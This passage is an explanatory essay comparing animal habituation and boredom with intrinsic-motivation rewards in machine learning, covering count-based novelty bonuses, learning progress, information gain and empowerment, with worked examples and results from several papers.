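A count-based bonus lacks the features of habituation that depend on intensity and timing. Animals habituate quickly to faint stimuli and sometimes not at all to very strong ones. *Habituation as optimal filtering* explains this as learning about danger. An animal learns from a repeated faint noise that nothing bad is happening, but a repeated loud noise can confirm that something is wrong, so the response grows. A count goes up by one however strong the stimulus is and however long ago the last visit was.

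*Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* illustrates dishabituation, in which a different stimulus revives a response, with a cat that has stopped turning its head towards a bell. If a mouse runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn once more. A program that keeps a lifelong count of each stimulus would earn a bonus for the mouse, but its bonus for the bell would not recover.

Like the bonus, a model designed specifically to describe habituation can fail most of the ten marks. The equations for a slime mould in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* reproduce only the first two. But one of those two is recovery, which the lifelong count does not reproduce.

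### Machines that forget

Some roboticists built recovery in deliberately. Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000), in *A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot*, rejected a simple counter partly because it cannot forget. They wanted a robot on patrol to keep noticing rare events, such as people walking past. Their program sorts the robot's sonar readings into groups and gives each group a response strength $y$, which changes according to

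$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha\,(y_0 - y) - S$$

Here $S$ is the strength of the stimulus, $y_0$ is the full-strength response, $\alpha$ governs recovery and $\tau$ sets how quickly the response changes. With $y_0 = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.05$, a constant stimulus of strength 1 reduces the response to about 0.05. Once the stimulus stops, $S$ is zero and the response climbs back towards 1.

Marsland and colleagues made recovery slow. A fully habituated response took about 280 further readings to recover, or 28 metres of travel at one reading every 10 centimetres. To test this, they let the robot learn a corridor, then opened a door and sent it down the same 10-metre route three more times. The open door was novel at first and became familiar, while the closed door, which the robot had learned to ignore, became more and more novel.

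The robot's response therefore recovers when a stimulus stays away, whereas a bonus based on a plain count does not. However, the equation makes a stronger stimulus lower the response further, which is the opposite of what happens in animals. A rat can also recover in an empty cage, but the robot recovers only by taking other readings, so a week in storage would not restore its response.

Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced a popular neural novelty detector in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). A fixed neural network with random settings turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the second network trains on them. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists it as a serious drawback that the bonus disappears once the second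 network has adapted well enough.

Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, found that a novelty bonus can also rise for states the agent has already visited. Neural networks often lose old knowledge as they learn new things, and a novelty detector that has forgotten a state will reward the agent for it again. In the video game *Jamesbond*, every episode starts with the same screen, yet the bonus for that screen kept rising during training.

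An experiment in a grid of 100 squares revealed the cause. The agent wandered at random and could not return to its starting square until the episode ended. When every episode lasted 200 steps, the bonus for the starting square kept falling. When episodes grew longer, or a single episode never ended, the bonus rose because the network trained more on other squares between visits. *Jamesbond* is similar because better players survive longer and reach new scenes.

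This only partly resembles recovery with rest. The agent kept seeing the opening screen, so the screen became more novel with repetition, which is the reverse of habituation. New scenes may also have revived the bonus for old ones, somewhat as the mouse revived the cat's response to the bell. In *Jamesbond*, the bonus in several dangerous situations fell between 20 million and 60 million frames of training, then was higher again at 100 million. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the agent had begun to reach an ocean scene with unfamiliar enemies. That would be a very slow kind of dishabituation, but nobody tested it separately.

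Forgetting makes the agent perform worse. Hwang and colleagues demonstrated this with plain counts, which let them control exactly how much the agent forgot. The agent had to pass through a series of rooms to reach a goal, and without a bonus it never learned to. With a lifelong count, it achieved an average reward of about 0.6 within 10 million steps. It did worse when the counts shrank by 0.05 per cent at every iteration, and it earned almost nothing when they shrank by 0.1 per cent. As the counts shrink, the bonus for returning to the first room grows again, so the agent has less reason to go on to the last.

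One remedy for neural novelty detectors is to keep a separate detector for each part of a game, storing it when the agent leaves and reloading it when the agent returns. This improved scores in games with very varied scenes. It also makes the agent less like an animal, because it is meant to stop the novelty bonus from recovering while the agent is elsewhere.

### Why a fading bonus is not satiation

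The count-based bonus does not satiate, so a lot of recent novelty does not reduce the reward for the next new state. After a million steps in the world of 100 states, each visit to an old state earns 0.01. If a door then opens onto a 101st state, the first visit to it earns 1, as much as the first visit to any of the others did. That first visit would earn 1 whether the agent had discovered a thousand new states in the previous hour or none for a year.

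Butler's monkeys, by contrast, opened the door more often after longer confinement. The formula cannot reproduce this because it contains only a separate count for each state, with no regulated quantity that falls when the agent goes without novelty.

Resets and forgetting restore the reward for old states, so they pass the deprivation test in a limited sense. But the reward does not return because the agent has been deprived of novelty. An episodic count resets when the episode ends, even if the agent has encountered new things throughout, and what a neural detector forgets depends on what else it has been learning. The bonus also never turns negative, unlike the value of the fifth meal in the example of the hungry animal.

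Burda and colleagues considered the objection that, in a neural novelty detector, a powerful enough learning procedure could make the second network match the random one on every possible input. Even a completely new state would then earn no bonus. The result would resemble a general loss of appetite more than anything a count can produce, but it would be permanent. A designer who wants satiation has to add a separate need to explore that can be satisfied and later returns, an approach that researchers have compared with episodic novelty.

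### A display that keeps changing

Because the bonus depends on how often something has appeared, an agent can earn more from variety than from learning something important. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display stays switched off. If it plays, the display keeps showing random digits and colours. Watching the display teaches the agent nothing, because it already knows the rule behind it.

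The agent can make four observations, labelled 0 to 3, and earns $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for each one, where $N$ is the number of times it has already seen that label. After an inspection, it sees almost nothing but zeros and earns about 200 over 10,000 steps. If it plays and always presses the same button, it can make about half of its observations zeros and split the rest evenly between two other labels, which earns about 337 over the same number of steps.

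Viteri and colleagues prove that if the agent sums its reward over 64 or more steps, every reward-maximizing strategy skips the inspection. The loss is irreversible because waiting never settles the question the inspection would have answered at once. However long the alarm stays silent, it may still ring later.

The preference disappears if the agent adds up its reward over an unlimited future. Every strategy then has an infinite total and an average of zero per step, so all strategies tie on both measures, and neither gives the agent a reason to inspect.

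The example is artificial, and the proof covers only perfect maximisers of one particular bonus. A learning program might not find the best strategy, and a designer who counted something other than the four labels could get a different result. But the example shows that a bonus can fade as intended and still reward the less informative choice. Over any limited period, a reward for information gain would favour the inspection. In the experiment by Seiler and colleagues, the people who kept choosing the button with hundreds of unrelated pictures similarly preferred variety, though they had nothing important to find out.

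### When novelty should return

An episodic bonus makes most sense if the world changes between episodes, because a room that was familiar in one episode may have a different layout in the next. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested two episodic bonuses on agents with one of five kinds of memory network and on an agent with no memory, training each combination ten times.

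In one task, the agent had to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sent it back to the start, but the path did not change during the episode, so the agent could find the way by trial and error if it remembered its mistakes.

Without a bonus, the agents with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of episodes. One of the bonuses raised the best network's success rate from 17 to 63 per cent, but the weakest network's only from 14 to 17. With the bonus, the success rate of the agent without memory fell from 6 per cent to almost zero. The program that calculates the bonus records what has appeared in the episode, but the agent has no access to this record. An agent without memory therefore receives rewards for novelty that it cannot recognise.

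The bonuses also helped agents that were otherwise too cautious. When each step off the path carried a penalty of 1/128 of the reward for success, every agent without a bonus ended with a success rate of zero. With either bonus, the two best networks again succeeded more than half the time. But in a task where symbols appeared on a fixed schedule and the agent had to repeat them in reverse, the bonuses made almost no difference, because the agent could not discover anything sooner by exploring.

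Restoring novelty can be a mistake if the world stays the same. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) worked with agents that explore web applications by clicking and typing. An agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its action runs code in the application that has not run before, and 0 otherwise. Returning to the start page doesn't reset the record of which code has run. They argue that if old states could become novel again, the agent could collect rewards by cycling through a few of them.

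The agent receives this bonus only once for each piece of code it reaches, so the amount of code in the application limits the total. In some applications, including the video service Youku, every agent stopped finding new code early on, probably because there was little left to find.

Tian and colleagues used the reward to select 24,000 training examples from 86 applications, and trained a language model with a compressed memory to imitate them. In ten unseen applications, the model found new code on an average of 20.7 of 50 steps. Two other open models of similar size averaged 8.4 and 5.9. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a full record of what it had done, averaged 19.9 from text alone and 20.9 with screenshots.

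The results suggest that memory helps an agent avoid what it has already tried. They are weaker evidence that novelty must never return, because the experiment did not test a version in which novelty returned. The two approaches are compatible because they suit different situations. The web agent returns to the same application in each episode, whereas an episodic bonus is useful when a new episode brings something new to learn.

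### Novelty bonuses for language models

Language models now often learn mathematics by trying many solutions and receiving a reward when a program confirms the answer. A novelty bonus could encourage them to try unfamiliar methods. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that adding the bonus directly to the reward does harm. When every output received the bonus, training became unstable because a model could increase its reward just by producing "novel garbage". A model that can keep producing new nonsense is like an agent in a world that never runs out of new states.

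Giving the bonus only for correct answers prevents that, but it did not solve the problem. On five mathematics tests, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 43.4 per cent of problems at the first attempt before this training, 45.6 per cent after training without the bonus, and 45.1 per cent after training with it. The loss from adding the bonus was small, but general abilities that the mathematics reward did not check, such as factual knowledge and following instructions, were also worse than before training.

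Punjwani and Goldblum then gave the bonus to separate "explorer" models. They kept the explorers' short, correct solutions and used them to train another model, which never received a novelty bonus. After several rounds, that model solved 51.8 per cent of the problems. Ordinary training for four times as many steps reached 47.3 per cent.

The explorers used random network distillation, with a new pair of networks in every round, so solutions that had become familiar could count as novel again. Punjwani and Goldblum also reduced the weight of the bonus on a fixed schedule, from 0.75 in the first round to 0.25 in the fourth, regardless of how much novelty the explorers had found.

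## Can a machine get bored?

A count-based bonus fades as the agent's visits add up, whether or not the agent learned anything from them. Boredom seems to depend on learning as well as repetition. People will repeat a piano exercise while they are improving, and tire of it once they can play it or decide they never will. In 1991 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to give machines something similar.

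### Schmidhuber's curious controllers

Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) describes a program in which a controller chooses actions and a world model learns to predict what the controller will observe next. The controller earns a reward when the model's predictions are wrong, so it seeks out situations that the model can't yet predict. The model then trains on those situations and its errors shrink. This lowers the reward, which at first produced curiosity and now produces boredom, and the controller moves on to other situations.

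This works only if the errors shrink. A second paper from the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), therefore changed the reward. The controller now sought situations where it had learned to expect to learn something, which means it responded to changes in the reliability of the model's predictions. Schmidhuber found that, in a partly random artificial environment, this could train a world model better than older methods such as random search.

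### Error, progress and information

The first controller's reward is *prediction error*, the distance between what the model predicted and what happened. The second's is *learning progress*, the rate at which the agent's predictions improve. A related reward from statistics, *information gain*, is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. If $E$ is the error and $H$ is the uncertainty in bits, one experience earns

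$$r_{\text{error}} = E_{\text{before}}, \qquad r_{\text{progress}} = E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}}, \qquad r_{\text{information}} = H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose an agent can practise a task that it can learn or a task whose outcome is random.

| Attempt | Error on learnable task | Progress | Average error on random task | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 16 | – |
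| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error collects 28 from six attempts at the learnable task and 96 from six at the random one, so it will choose the random task indefinitely. An agent rewarded for learning progress will practise the learnable task until it has mastered it, and then has no reason to continue with either. It gets no reward from a task it has mastered, can't learn or isn't yet ready to learn, so it can give up too soon on a task it could learn later.

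The progress in the table adds up to 16, the agent's starting error. The terms cancel as they did in Keramati and Gutkin's sum of drives, so a single task can never yield more total progress than its starting error. If the agent forgets, its error rises and its progress is negative, which cancels the reward for relearning. But if a designer rounds negative rewards up to zero, the agent could earn reward forever by forgetting and relearning the same thing.

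The usual objection to using prediction error as a reward is that some things, such as random noise, never become predictable. An agent watching television static can never predict the next picture, so its reward never fades. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, give the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. Rewarding learning progress avoids this problem only if the designer measures progress carefully. Oudeyer and Kaplan formalise Schmidhuber's version as the error on an observation before the model trains on it minus the error on the same observation afterwards. By this measure, a program that memorised each picture of static would appear to make excellent progress, although its prediction of the next picture would be no better.

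Information gain handles noise by separating what the agent doesn't know from what nobody could predict. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) estimate it by training several models and subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual models from the uncertainty of their average prediction. If one model predicts with certainty that a door leads to a kitchen and another that it leads to a bedroom, their average prediction is 50–50, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. Each model alone has none, so the estimated gain from opening the door is 1 bit. If both models assign a 50% chance to a coin landing heads, the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and there is nothing to learn from the toss.

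### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Learning progress is harder to measure when an agent can do many different things. If a robot stops trying to predict the motion of a leaf in the wind and looks at a white wall instead, its prediction errors drop sharply, even though it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues' method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, deals with this by comparing errors only within one kind of situation.

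1. The robot stores every experience, including what it sensed, what it did and what happened next. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region contains too many experiences, the program splits it in two. It makes the cut that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
4. The program averages a region's recent errors and subtracts the result from the average a little earlier. The difference is the region's learning progress.
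5. The robot considers possible actions, finds the region that each belongs to, and usually chooses the one with the most progress. Sometimes it acts at random, which lets it discover progress elsewhere.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds near a toy. High-pitched sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance between them was easy to predict. Medium-pitched sounds made the toy stop, and the distance then depended on how the robot moved its wheels. Low-pitched sounds made the toy move at random. After about 250 actions with no preference, the robot concentrated on the high-pitched sounds. Later it switched to the medium-pitched sounds, and it consistently avoided the low-pitched ones. It learned to predict the distance after medium-pitched sounds about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

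In the second experiment, the researchers put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. In a typical run, the robot first only looked around, then tried biting in every direction, then bashing in every direction. It then concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, and later on bashing the other one. Since each run took hours, the researchers built a simulation from recordings of the robot and ran it 200 times. The full sequence appeared in 34 per cent of the runs. The robot went through a period of regularly successful biting in every run, and of successful bashing in 78 per cent.

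This is boredom in the functional sense, because the robot abandons an activity when it stops learning from it. But rest does not restore its interest. The program's estimate for a region changes only when the robot acts there, so the high sounds would be just as uninteresting after a month without them. In the run described above, the robot dropped successful biting and later took it up again, but the time away may not have caused the return. A few random bites could have revealed that there was more to learn.

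Oudeyer and colleagues compare their system with the drives that maintain food levels and body heat, because it also controls an internal variable. But the robot tries to maximize its learning progress, whereas hunger keeps energy near a set point. There is no level at which the robot has learned too much, although it can run out of things to learn.

### Adaptive and fixed motivations

Oudeyer and Kaplan call a motivation *adaptive* if the same situation can be more or less interesting at different points in the agent's development, and *fixed* if the situation is always equally interesting. Rewards based on a learned model are usually adaptive. Oudeyer and Kaplan's example of a fixed motivation is a reward for synchrony, which is high when many of a robot's sensors and motors change together. A robot with this reward might bang a drum forever, because each beat is as synchronised as the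 first.

A motivation can be adaptive and still not produce boredom. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a reward for familiarity, equal to a constant divided by the prediction error, so the better the agent can predict a situation, the more it is drawn to it. A reward for prediction error falls as the agent learns, but it stays high in front of a television showing unpredictable noise, where there is nothing to learn. To produce boredom, a reward has to fall with experience even when the agent learns nothing.

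### Maps that habituate

Some designers of robots and games used repetition instead of learning progress. The novelty detector that Marsland and colleagues built for their patrol robot is a habituating version of a self-organising map, a grid of artificial neurons in which neighbours learn to respond to similar inputs. When one neuron habituates, its neighbours do too, but more slowly, so familiarity spreads to similar inputs, as it did in Montgomery's rats.

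That robot habituated but did not get bored in any useful sense, because it followed the same route whatever its detector registered. In the 2000s, Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher used habituating maps to choose actions for computer-controlled characters in role-playing games. Moderately novel events motivated a character most, so motivation plotted against novelty forms an upside-down U like Hebb's. A villager could practise chopping wood until the task became too familiar, then turn to mining, without a script for when to switch. Since the map's responses recover, chopping wood could become attractive again. A learning-progress reward would bring the villager back only if it still had something to learn about the task.

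### Getting bored with one's own habits

In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) treat boredom and curiosity as two processes that reinforce each other. Their agent has a *forward model*, which predicts what will happen after a given action, and a *meta-model*, which predicts what will happen next without knowing the action and so has to learn what the agent usually does. Yu and colleagues compare the agent to a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog learns where the child tends to throw, and the child has to invent new throws to keep the dog interested.

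Boredom is the shrinking of the gap between the two models' predictions, which the program measures as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the forward model gives an outcome probability 1 and the meta-model gives it probability $q$, the gap is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. Suppose the agent always turns left at a junction. The meta-model first gives the left-hand room a probability of 1/4, so the gap is 2 bits. Training raises the probability to 1/2 and then to 1, which reduces the gap to 1 bit and then to zero. The agent's reward is the reduction in the gap, 1 bit each time. Turning left then brings no further reward, but turning right would open a new gap because the meta-model would predict the result poorly.

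In this design, the agent prefers the places where it will get bored fastest, because the meta-model learns fastest there. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded for the size of the gap, rather than for how much it shrinks, would become fixated on a few outcomes.

The reward has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's, a drive before minus a drive after, with zero as the set point. But an animal's energy deficit returns by itself as the body burns fuel, while this agent has to reopen the gap by behaving differently. Doing so also loses the agent no reward. In the model of hunger, an animal that starved itself lost as much reward as it later gained by eating, even before discounting. Here, the program calculates both gaps for the same action, so it never subtracts reward when the agent makes itself surprising again. If the meta-model forgot old habits, the agent could earn reward indefinitely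 by alternating between periods of turning left and turning right. Yu and colleagues train the meta-model on stored experience, which should make this harder.

The experiment placed the agent in a simulated square where one point pulled it in and others pushed it away. The agent had 30,000 steps to collect experience, then trained for a period without acting. A test then measured how well the agent's forward model predicted the whole environment, compared with four other agents and a model trained on evenly sampled data, with 128 runs each.

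| What determined the training data | Average final error |
|---|---|
| Even sampling of the whole environment | 0.84% |
| Boredom reward | 1.24% |
| Learning progress | 1.29% |
| Rewards replayed from the boredom agent's record | 1.30% |
| Random rewards | 1.63% |
| Random movement | 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that boredom improves learning. The boredom agent beat the learning-progress agent by more than chance would explain, but by only 0.05 percentage points. All the other agents did much better than the randomly moving agent, which failed mainly because the point of attraction captured it. Boredom doesn't explain this larger difference, because even an agent with meaningless random rewards got most of that improvement.

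### A reward that faded and rose again

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, applied learning progress to larger environments. One neural network predicts the next observation. A second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. A single comparison of old and new errors can be negative even when the first network has learned something, so the second network is used to reduce the effect of chance.

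Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the gain is zero. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, which goes a little further than the proof, because a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two experiences earns more.

Researchers also tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player must make many correct moves before scoring any points. The intrinsic reward gradually faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn. After about 20 million steps, the agent entered a part of the game it had never seen, and the reward rose sharply. The agent began to score at around that time, while rival methods needed more than 40 million steps to reach comparable scores. The rise in reward resembles a rat's reaction to a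 second object after it has lost interest in the first. It was caused by the new region rather than time away from the old one, so it differs from an appetite that returns after deprivation.

The learning-progress method outperforms its rivals mostly in noisy environments. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, its agent reached 1,434 on average when one wall showed random pixels, more than any rival. Without noise, a rival that rewards distance from earlier states did slightly better. In a simpler task with a car in a valley, the learning-progress agent covered 76.5 per cent of the possible states without noise, behind four of its six rivals, the best of which covered 91.2 per cent. With noise, its coverage fell only to 67.0 per cent, the highest of any method, but its lead over the runner-up (61.0 per cent) is uncertain because each method had only five runs and the results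 varied widely.

Measuring error on a logarithmic scale removes the limit on total reward in the earlier table. On an ordinary scale, reducing an error from 16 to 8 earns a reward of 8, while reducing it from 2 to 1 earns only 1. On a logarithmic scale, every halving earns the same reward, about 0.69, so if an agent could keep halving its error forever, its total reward would grow without limit. Real networks eventually stop improving, but this is due to the limits of the network and noise in the world rather than the formula.

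### How much is there to learn?

Information gain has a clearer ceiling. Suppose a locked box has exactly one of four codes, all equally likely. The agent's uncertainty is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A clue that rules out two codes brings 1 bit, and a clue that rules out one of the remaining two brings another. After that, no clue can bring anything. In general, if $H_0$ is the starting uncertainty and $H_n$ is what remains after $n$ observations, the gains add up to

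$$(H_0 - H_1) + (H_1 - H_2) + \dots + (H_{n-1} - H_n) = H_0 - H_n$$

With a finite list of possibilities, uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed $H_0$. The agent can collect at most 2 bits, however many clues it reads.

Some programs measure the gain as the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. This distance is never negative, and the ceiling then applies only to the expected total. Suppose an agent thinks its keys are almost certainly in its coat, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that they are in the fridge. Its starting uncertainty is about 0.011 bits. If it opens the fridge and finds them, its beliefs move by $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. But it expects to find them there only once in a thousand times, and the average over both outcomes is again about 0.011 bits. The average uses the agent's starting beliefs, so a badly mistaken agent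 can gain much more than it expected.

Caron and colleagues prove a related result, that the bonus for each new observation tends to zero as the agent learns a fixed set of rules. The total can still grow without limit, as it does with a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The rate in their proof depends on how complicated the rules are. In one fairly simple case it is $n^{-1/3}$, and a bonus that fell exactly that slowly would also add up without limit.

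If the range of possibilities is endless, there is no limit to the total information an agent can gain. Suppose the agent is measuring a single number, such as the exact length of a table, and each measurement contains some random error. If its initial uncertainty is about as large as the error of one measurement, $n$ measurements provide a total of $\tfrac12\log_2(1+n)$ bits. That is 3.3 bits after a hundred measurements, 6.6 after ten thousand and 10 after a million. The total never stops growing because there is always another decimal place to learn, but each additional bit takes about four times as many measurements.

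A changing world removes the ceiling much faster. If someone resets the box to a random code every night, the agent can gain 2 bits a day, or 730 bits a year. Change can also make curiosity return after deprivation. Suppose a light in another room has a 10 per cent chance of being switched on or off each day. An agent that checked it yesterday is uncertain by about 0.47 bits. An agent that has stayed away for a week is uncertain by about 0.97 bits, so it has about twice as much reason to look. This is the closest any of these rewards comes to hunger. Looking satisfies the agent, its interest grows again while it stays away, and a single look never brings more than 1 bit. But this works only if the agent knows the light may have changed.

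### Yudkowsky's defence of boredom

Suppose the world is fixed and an agent has learned everything useful about it. In his essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued that a rational agent would then find the best option it could and repeat it.

For example, an agent knows a café where lunch is worth 7 points. An untried café has a 20 per cent chance of serving lunches worth 10 points, and otherwise its lunches are worth nothing. Trying it loses the agent 5 points on average, because the expected lunch is worth 2 instead of 7. But there is a 20 per cent chance of gaining 3 points on every later day, or 0.6 a day on average, so trying it is worthwhile if at least nine days remain afterwards. An agent with a thousand days left should therefore try all such cafés early on and then eat the same lunch at the best one for the rest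 of its life.

People tire of a favourite lunch even when they know that the alternatives are worse. Yudkowsky thought this was good, and he counted boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the human qualities that matter most to the value of the future. A powerful machine without boredom might fill the future with copies of one excellent experience. He accepted that some repetition is harmless, since nobody should want to get bored with breathing. But he thought that playing the same level of a video game forever would be a terrible waste, even if the colours changed slightly each time.

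The results on information gain partly support him. Caron and colleagues also prove that, as the agent learns, its combined reward comes to match the reward for its assigned task alone. They present this as an advantage, because curiosity helps at the beginning and then fades. But it also means the agent ends up repeating whatever suits the task best.

Because the world changes, a rational agent should never stop exploring. But it would go back to an old café to find out whether the chef had left, not because it was tired of its usual lunch. If the usual lunch were reliably the best, the agent would still eat it nearly every day.

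A better reply is that boredom can be part of what an agent values. Suppose one café's lunch is worth 10 points and another's is worth 9, but each loses 2 points whenever the agent eats it two days running, and recovers after a day off. A perfectly rational agent would then alternate between the cafés forever, even with nothing left to learn about either. So the difference is whether an agent's goals include variety, and a rational agent can have either kind of goal. Yudkowsky could accept this, since his main claim is that designers shouldn't expect a love of variety to appear by itself in a machine that explores only to find the best option.

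Repetition probably doesn't make people bored with every pleasure, and it probably shouldn't. The Oxford students still liked roast beef after eating their fill of it, and Humphrey's monkeys kept their pleasure in colours after they had lost interest in the pictures. Many people listen to the same song for decades. A machine that copied human boredom would have to copy these exceptions too, so a single rule that made every reward fade with repetition would not be enough.

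### What the machines leave out

None of this shows that a machine feels bored, as a person does when time drags. People can be bored by a lecture that would teach them a great deal if they could concentrate, whereas the same lecture would reward a learning-progress agent. Psychologists also disagree about what boredom does to the body. Yu and colleagues cite some studies in which bored people had a faster heart rate and others that link boredom to low arousal. They suggest the difference may depend on whether a person is free to do something else. Their agent has no equivalent of either condition.

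A reward of zero doesn't have to be unpleasant, either. A learning-progress agent leaves a mastered task because another task offers more reward. If no task offers any, it has no preference between them, whereas a bored person in a waiting room is restless. A designer could subtract 1 point from every reward so that a lack of progress counted as a punishment. But if the agent can't end its run, this lowers the value of every course of action by the same amount, and its best policy stays the same. Its choices therefore can't show whether an hour without learning is neutral or miserable for it.

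## Does empowerment ever satiate?

A robot that seeks learning progress leaves a skill once it has mastered it, but empowerment rewards an agent for being in a position to use its skills, whether or not it has anything left to learn. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They liked homeostasis because it tells an organism which states to seek, but evolution had to select every variable that a body regulates, and they wanted one quantity that would suit any agent. Money, high status among chimpanzees and a large choice of moves in Othello all provide more options, so the researchers proposed measuring options directly.

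### Control in bits

Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions over a given horizon can carry into its later observations. Suppose the agent sets a switch and then looks at a lamp. If someone who saw only the lamp could work out the position of the switch, the action has carried information into the observation. The amount is the *mutual information* between the action $A$ and the observation $S$:

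$$I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$$

The fraction is the probability of an observation after one action divided by its average probability across actions. If the lamp always matches the switch and the agent uses both positions equally often, the fraction is 1/0.5 = 2 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the agent does, the fraction is 1 and the mutual information is zero. If the lamp matches the switch nine times out of ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

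An agent that never touches the switch carries no information into the lamp, however well the switch works. Empowerment removes this dependence on the agent's habits by taking the best case, which engineers call the capacity of a channel. For a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, it is

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n})$$

Empowerment depends on what an agent could do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that an agent seeking empowerment only calculates how its actions could affect the world, and need not carry any of them out.

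Mutual information can also be written as $H(S) - H(S \mid A)$, the uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the two terms as variety and controllability. Television static varies a lot, but the variation doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so the two terms are equal and their difference is zero. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore gains nothing from static, which can trap an agent that seeks prediction error.

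### The thousandth visit

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has one outcome, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. Uncertainty about the outcome can't exceed the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, and the agent reaches that limit by picking one action sequence for each outcome and using those sequences equally often.

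Klyubin and his colleagues' first example was an endless grid in which the agent can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, and always knows its position. In $n$ steps it can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells.

| Steps ahead | Possible action sequences | Cells within reach | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 |

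The formula contains no record of where the agent has been. With a horizon of ten steps, a cell has an empowerment of 7.79 bits on both the first visit and the thousandth, and the value doesn't fall if the agent stays there. Empowerment therefore fails the test of consumption, and deprivation has no lost value to restore. An agent locked in a corner for a week will head for the open floor when the door opens, but its drive to do so will be no stronger than after a minute.

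The empowerment agent in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) looks one step ahead, moves to the neighbouring state with the most empowerment, and chooses at random when states tie. Every cell of the endless grid has the same empowerment, so the agent would wander at random there. In a walled room 11 cells wide and 11 long, it can reach 21 cells within five steps from a corner (4.39 bits) and 61 from the centre (5.93 bits), so it should walk to the centre and stop.

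Its reward continues, however. An agent that collects its current empowerment at every step earns about 59,300 bits in 10,000 steps at the centre, and the total grows without limit. A designer could instead reward only increases in empowerment and subtract decreases. The terms would cancel as they did for hunger, and the walk from corner to centre would earn 1.54 bits in total.

### Two ceilings

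The empowerment of a single moment does have a ceiling if the agent's actions and observations are finite in number. Uncertainty can never be negative, so $H(S) - H(S \mid A)$ can't exceed $H(S)$, which is at most the logarithm of the number of distinguishable observations. Mutual information is symmetrical, so it also equals $H(A) - H(A \mid S)$ and can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that with $|A|$ actions there are $|A|^n$ sequences of length $n$. Together these give

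$$\mathcal{E} \le \min\big(\log_2 |S|,\; n \log_2 |A|\big)$$

In the endless grid, there are nearly ten million possible sequences of ten actions, which could encode up to 23.2 bits, but most of them lead to cells that other sequences also reach.

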